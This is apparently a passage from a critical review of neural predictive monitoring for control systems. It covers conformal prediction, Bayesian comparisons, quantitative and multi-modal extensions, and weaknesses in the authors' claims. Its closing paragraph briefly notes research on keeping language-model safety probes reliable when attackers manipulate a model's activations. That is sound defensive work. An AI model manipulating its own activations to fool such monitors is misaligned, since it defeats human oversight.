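The conformal version detected 99.53% of errors on average and rejected about 5% of predictions. Variational inference detected 86.18% and rejected 5.19%. Bortolussi and colleagues report that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo detected 95.27% and rejected 9.87% on average, but these means leave out the spiking neuron, where it rejected more than a fifth of predictions. Across all six systems, it detected 95.9% and rejected 11.9%.

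The Bayesian networks also made more errors to begin with. Out of 60,000 predictions, the conformal version left about 2 errors undetected, compared with about 45 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and about 87 for variational inference.

The conformal version is clearly the best of the three as built, but some of the article's claims go further than its results. Bortolussi and colleagues write in the abstract that the conformal version "consistently outperforms" the Bayesian approach, and in the results section that it does so on all metrics. Yet variational inference rejected fewer predictions on the pendulum and the water tank, and its network was slightly more accurate on the pendulum, at 99.72% against 99.55%. They also write that the Bayesian version always recognises at least 85% of the errors. With variational inference, it recognised less than 85% on three systems, and it missed a quarter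 of the errors on the water tank.

These results also don't show whether conformal scores measure uncertainty better than Bayesian ones, because the two versions differ in the network, the uncertainty measure and the rejection classifier. They also trade off missed errors against rejections differently. On the water tank, variational inference rejected 1.06% of predictions and the conformal version 4.40%, so variational inference might have caught many of the errors it missed with a threshold that rejected more predictions. A fair test would compare error detection at equal rejection rates, preferably with the same underlying network. Bortolussi and colleagues attribute the gap to the Bayesian version's several layers of approximation, which is plausible, and they expect the Bayesian version to do better on noisy or partly observed systems.

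Paoletti and colleagues make a stronger, practical objection that the Bayesian version needs careful tuning for each system and that the settings can stop working when the data change. When they added random states to the water tank's data and kept the old settings for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, accuracy fell from 97.5% to 91.86% and detection from 96.8% to 52.58%. Retuning raised them to 98.59% and 96.45%. Active learning changes the data in every round, so a designer might have to retune each time.

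### Computing costs

On a 24-core computer with 128 GB of memory, the conformal version took about 2 milliseconds to make a forecast and decide whether to accept it. It took 4 milliseconds for the helicopter, which has a larger calibration set. The Bayesian versions took about 8 to 31 milliseconds because they run the network 100 times. On most systems, initial training took about 3 minutes for the conformal version and 11 minutes for the Bayesian ones. For the helicopter, it took 6.5 minutes for the conformal version and two to three hours for the Bayesian ones.

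dReal needed about 1.5 minutes to label 100 states of the cruise controller and 4 minutes for 100 states of the water tank, or roughly 0.9 and 2.4 seconds per state. NPM is therefore about 450 times faster on the first and 1,100 times faster on the second. At that rate, a fresh calibration set of 6,000 states would take about four hours for the water tank.

The speedup is much smaller for the deterministic systems. In the 2019 experiments, a full round of active learning for the neuron took about ten minutes, during which the simulator labelled roughly 11,000 states. The simulator therefore took at most about 0.05 seconds per state on average. NPM takes up to 2 milliseconds, so it may be only tens of times faster.

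The cruise controller shows how retraining and the oracle could work together at runtime. Its time bound is 10 seconds, so an answer from dReal after 0.9 seconds can still be useful. At ten forecasts a second, dReal would have to check a rejected state every 3 seconds on average at the initial rejection rate of 3.46%, and every 20 seconds at the rate of 0.51% after retraining. A desktop computer could easily keep up with the lower rate, except when the system stays near the boundary and many rejections come close together.

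## Later versions and reception

The original NPM monitor needs the exact state of the system and gives only a yes-or-no forecast. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, with various co-authors, have extended the method to work with noisy sensors that leave some variables unmeasured, to handle systems that behave partly at random, and to predict how close a system will come to danger.

### Noisy and partial observations

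In their 2021 work on partial observability, Cairoli and colleagues give the monitor a sequence of 32 recent measurements instead of the state, because a single measurement rarely determines the state. The helicopter model, for example, has 28 variables, but the monitor receives only noisy altitude readings.

Cairoli and colleagues compare two designs. The end-to-end design uses one convolutional network to forecast directly from the measurements. The two-step design uses one network to reconstruct the full states and a second to classify them. They train these two networks separately and then together, so the classifier learns to work with estimated states as well as exact ones.

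On 10,000 test sequences, they obtained these results for five of their six systems (accuracy, then detection rate, then rejection rate):

| System | End-to-end | Two-step |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 96.27% / 93.48% / 27.32% | 98.42% / 91.14% / 10.01% |
| Coupled oscillators | 99.19% / 100% / 5.75% | 99.68% / 100% / 3.51% |
| Water tank | 98.93% / 95.51% / 7.45% | 98.93% / 96.26% / 10.46% |
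| Enzyme model | 98.88% / 99.11% / 7.39% | 99.24% / 100% / 6.11% |
| Helicopter | 99.63% / 100% / 8.47% | 99.84% / 100% / 4.03% |

On the sixth, the spiking neuron, the two-step monitor produced 234 false positives, so its accuracy there was below 98%.

Cairoli and colleagues conclude that the two-step design is somewhat better. Over all six systems, it rejected about 9% of predictions, compared with about 11% for the end-to-end design, and it was at least as accurate on all five systems in the table. But its rejection rate is lower only because of the pendulum. Without that system, the averages imply rejection rates of about 9% for the two-step design and about 8% for the end-to-end design.

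The pendulum is hard to monitor because the monitor receives a noisy measurement of ω/2 + cos θ − 1, where θ is the angle from vertical and ω is the angular velocity. Two pendulums with the same velocity, leaning left and right by the same angle, give the same reading, even though one is swinging back towards vertical and the other is falling. The monitor has to use changes in the readings to distinguish them. The two-step design probably does better because it also learns from the true states during training.

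#### Coverage and empty sets

Cairoli and colleagues set ε to 0.05, so the prediction sets should contain the true label 95% of the time. Before retraining, coverage was between 94.8% and 96.6% on the systems where they compare the two designs. After one round of active learning, coverage was mostly above 97%, although retraining voids the formal guarantee.

The end-to-end helicopter monitor shows that coverage can be a poor measure of accuracy. Its network was right 99.63% of the time, but its prediction sets contained the true label only 95.03% of the time. The share of sets with exactly one label was also 95.03%, so at least 4.6% of the sets must have been empty. With ε at 0.05, the method leaves out the true label for 5% of states even if the network gets nearly all of them right, by returning an empty set wherever the network is slightly less certain than usual. For a network this accurate,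 a much smaller ε would give more useful sets.

Cairoli and colleagues attribute the rise in coverage after retraining to better accuracy. But for the helicopter, accuracy rose by 0.23 percentage points and coverage by 2.62, so accuracy cannot explain most of the rise. The rest must come from fewer empty sets, which adding difficult states to the calibration set should produce.

Retraining also had a cost on the end-to-end pendulum monitor. Rejections fell from 27.32% to 15.44%, but undetected errors rose from 21 to 37, and undetected false negatives from 7 to 16. (The reported accuracy of 99.47% after retraining looks like a misprint, since the error counts imply about 97%.)

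#### Data that arrive in sequence

All these results use independently drawn sequences, whereas a running monitor receives overlapping ones. Cairoli and colleagues also trained and tested on windows that slide along simulated trajectories. The mean rejection rate rose to 14.6% for the end-to-end design and 16.7% for the two-step design, and the two-step design was now less accurate than the end-to-end design on four of the six systems. On the neuron, the two-step design's accuracy was only 90.37%, and its rejection rule detected 81.93% of the errors. At ten forecasts a second, that would leave about ten undetected errors a minute.

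Coverage stayed between 93.4% and 95.9%, and Cairoli and colleagues conclude that the guarantee holds in practice. But this coverage is an average over about 1,000 separate trajectories, so it gives the operator of a single run little assurance. A monitor that was right throughout nineteen runs and wrong throughout the twentieth would also have 95% coverage.

In another test, they raised the variance of the water tank's sensor noise from 0.01 to 0.25. Accuracy and error detection fell while rejections increased, so a sudden rise in rejections could warn an operator that the system has changed.

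### Random dynamics and richer requirements

If a system behaves partly at random, the same state can lead to a safe or an unsafe future, so a single label is not enough. In *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes*, Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi (2022) instead predict a range of outcomes, a method they call quantitative predictive monitoring (QPM).

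QPM handles requirements written in Signal Temporal Logic (STL), a formal language for statements about signals over time, such as "the temperature stays between 18 and 22 degrees for the next hour". Each trajectory has an STL robustness, a number that is positive if the trajectory satisfies the requirement and negative if it violates it. For the spiking neuron, the requirement could be that the potential stays above −68.5. The robustness is then the lowest potential plus 68.5, so a trajectory with a minimum of −67 has a robustness of 1.5, and one with a minimum of −70 has a robustness of −1.5.

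From each state, the random dynamics produce a distribution of robustness values. A small network learns to predict its 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. For a quantile at level u, the training penalty for predicting q when the robustness turns out to be r is:

u · max(r − q, 0) + (1 − u) · max(q − r, 0)

At u = 0.05, a prediction that is too high gets 19 times the loss of one that is too low by the same amount. The prediction that minimizes the average loss is therefore the value with 5% of outcomes below it.

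The network's quantiles may be wrong, so QPM corrects them with conformalised quantile regression. For each calibration trajectory with robustness r, it computes the nonconformity score:

α = max(q_lo − r, r − q_hi)

The score is positive if r lies outside the predicted interval and negative if it lies inside. QPM finds the value τ that 90% of the scores do not exceed, then widens the interval by τ at each end, or narrows it if τ is negative. The system will probably satisfy the requirement if the whole interval is above zero, and probably violate it if the whole interval is below zero. QPM marks the state as risky if the interval includes zero.

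Cairoli and colleagues tested QPM on simulations of anaesthesia delivery, a heated tank, buildings with up to eight heated rooms, and networks of up to six genes. Its intervals were on average 34% wider than the range that contained 90% of simulated outcomes, and 170% wider in the worst case. They write that the guarantees are always met and that fewer than 4% of predictions are wrong, but their tables include a coverage of 87.98% on the anaesthesia model and an error rate of 4.50% on a gene network. The theory guarantees 90% coverage only on average over possible calibration sets, so the 87.98% figure does not contradict it.

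Two of the paper's theoretical claims are too strong. The paper defines the problem as achieving 90% coverage from every individual state, but conformalised quantile regression guarantees that coverage only on average across states.

Cairoli and colleagues also claim that when a system must satisfy two requirements at once, the union of two 90% intervals, one for each requirement, has 90% coverage for the combination. This is not true in general. The robustness of the combination is the lower of the two requirements' robustness values. If each value falls below both intervals 10% of the time, and the two never do so together, the lower value is outside the union 20% of the time. In their experiments the union did cover more than 90%, probably because some misses were above the intervals. Their other method avoids the problem by combining the predicted quantiles first and then calibrating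 on the combined requirement. It also gave narrower intervals on average.

### Guarantees closer to the individual state

The journal version correctly states the guarantee as an average and then tries to strengthen it. A guarantee for every individual state is unattainable, so Cairoli, Kuipers and colleagues (2025) offer two compromises in *Conformal quantitative predictive monitoring of stochastic systems with conditional validity*.

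The first extends the separate guarantees for each class to QPM by calibrating separately on trajectories that satisfy the requirement and trajectories that violate it. The second calibrates each prediction on the ten calibration states nearest to the current one, which gives an approximate guarantee for that neighbourhood but requires a new calibration for each new state while the system runs.

The hardest test was a simulation of three moving agents, one of them an adversary, that must not collide. The monitor saw their positions but not their velocities:

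| Calibration | Correct | Uncertain | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69% | 27% | 4% |
| Separate for violations | 39.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Ten nearest states | 68.5% | 26% | 5.5% |

A prediction is "uncertain" if it marks a clearly safe or clearly unsafe state as risky. All the wrong predictions were the dangerous kind, where the monitor labeled a state safe when it was not.

Separate calibration nearly eliminated these errors but made most predictions uninformative. Whether a violation will occur is unknown when the monitor makes a prediction, so its interval must allow for one even at states where violations almost never happen. The effect was worse when Cairoli and colleagues predicted robustness in time, which measures how many steps pass before the requirement's truth value changes. Violations were so scarce in that data that the intervals averaged 2.03 in width on a scale from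 −1 to 1 and every prediction was uncertain, whereas all predictions were correct with ordinary calibration.

Local calibration has less of a downside. It made coverage more even across states. It also cut wrong predictions from 3.5% to 0.5% on the anaesthesia model, but slightly increased them in the three-agent test.

Cairoli and colleagues also calculate how much coverage might differ from 90% depending on the calibration set. For their smaller systems, they give a range of 89.6% to 90.3%, with 99% confidence. But this calculation treats the 50,000 calibration trajectories as independent, when 50 start from each of 1,000 states, so the true range is probably wider.

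### Separate intervals for separate behaviours

A car approaching a junction may turn left, turn right or go straight on. If turning right is illegal and the other two are safe, a single interval has to stretch from a clear violation to a comfortable margin, and the driver learns nothing about which choice is safe. GenQPM, which Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, introduced, produces a separate interval for each such mode of behaviour. (These modes are patterns in whole trajectories, unlike the discrete modes of a hybrid automaton.)

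GenQPM generates many possible future trajectories from the current state using a diffusion model, a type of network that produces examples by gradually removing noise from random input. A classifier sorts the trajectories by mode. The monitor then computes each trajectory's robustness and uses the 5% and 95% quantiles within each mode to form an interval, which it corrects using calibration trajectories from the same mode. If the requirement changes, the designer must recalculate the robustness values and recalibrate, but need not retrain the diffusion model.

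The table compares GenQPM with a version that ignores modes. GenQPM's width is the total width of its intervals, without counting overlaps twice:

| Task | Width, ignoring modes | Width, GenQPM | Coverage in each mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal with three stable levels | 23.20 | 10.80 | 90.5%, 90.4%, 89.9% |
| Junction, no right turn | 15.37 | 7.42 | 99.7%, 95.3%, 96.0% |
| Junction, distance from another car | 10.02 | 11.86 | 93.9%, 86.6%, 89.4% |
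| Junction, both rules and a pedestrian | 15.03 | 8.46 | 97.3%, 92.6%, 95.6% |
| Navigation among obstacles | 1.09 | infinite | 86.2%, 90.1%, 90.3%, 88.0% |

GenQPM roughly halved the interval width where the modes had very different outcomes. On the task with only the other car, every outcome was safe, and using separate intervals brought no improvement. On the navigation task, two of the four modes were rare, and the diffusion model generated too few examples of them to compute a finite interval. Cairoli and colleagues write that coverage always meets the 90% target in each mode, but the table includes coverage values as low as 86.2%.

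Exchangeability also fails when a car uses the intervals to choose a manoeuvre. If it turns left only when the intervals favour turning left, it will do so in different situations from those in the calibration data.

### Reception and alternatives

The tests of NPM and its extensions described above all come from papers co-written by Bortolussi, Cairoli or Paoletti, and they all use simulated systems. No outside group appears to have published work that reproduces the results, compares another method directly with NPM, or uses NPM on a real system.

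The clearest sign of outside interest is that Jyotirmoy Deshmukh and Lars Lindemann, who worked on a competing approach at the University of Southern California, became co-authors of GenQPM. In 2023 they and two colleagues had applied conformal prediction to networks that predict a system's trajectory, from which a monitor can calculate the robustness. As Cairoli and colleagues point out, that method predicts only the average trajectory, so it cannot supply the quantiles that GenQPM needs. QPM predicts robustness directly but needs a new network for each requirement. GenQPM combines the 2023 method's prediction of whole trajectories with QPM's use of quantiles.

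In 2020, Yel, Carpenter and colleagues also trained a network to predict reachability, but they used a verification tool to find regions of the state space where it might produce false negatives. An important advantage, in principle, is that a verifier can find errors that the network makes with very high confidence, which NPM's rejection rule accepts. In their 2021 journal article, Bortolussi and colleagues call the approach complementary to theirs but note that it supports only networks with sigmoid activations. Cairoli and colleagues add that such verification scales badly to large networks, though this objection is weaker for NPM's original networks, which have only 30 hidden neurons.

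Paoletti has since combined verification with conformal prediction. In a November 2025 talk at Oxford, he described a method for inputs that an attacker may have altered slightly. A verifier calculates each label's lowest possible nonconformity score under any alteration of a given size, and the prediction set includes every label whose lowest score is below the cut-off. The sets are larger, but the coverage guarantee still holds under attack.

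He also acknowledged in the talk that predictive monitoring has limits. He said it trades "hard" model-checking guarantees for probabilistic ones, and warned that the data a system receives in use differ from the calibration data "more frequent than not".

One remedy he presented is to reweight the calibration examples. If only the mix of states changes, and not the correct label for each state, a calibration state x gets the weight:

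w(x) = (density of x in use) / (density of x in the calibration data)

This could suit NPM because its designers often calibrate on uniformly drawn states that the system may rarely visit. A designer could estimate the weights from a log of visited states, without new oracle labels. But if the system stays in a small region, a few calibration states will carry most of the weight, and the prediction sets will be less informative.

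A change of controller is harder to correct for, because it also changes how the system behaves from each state onward. Paoletti reported such a test in a racing simulator. As the drivers' behaviour moved further from the calibration data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell from 94.26% to 92.99%, while an adjusted method stayed between 94.78% and 95.51%.

Paoletti is also applying these ideas to language models. Some safety monitors use probes, which are small classifiers that check a model's internal activations for signs of a concept. He aims to bound the probes' error rate even when an attacker manipulates those activations. He described the work, which Open Philanthropy had recently funded, as at an early stage.
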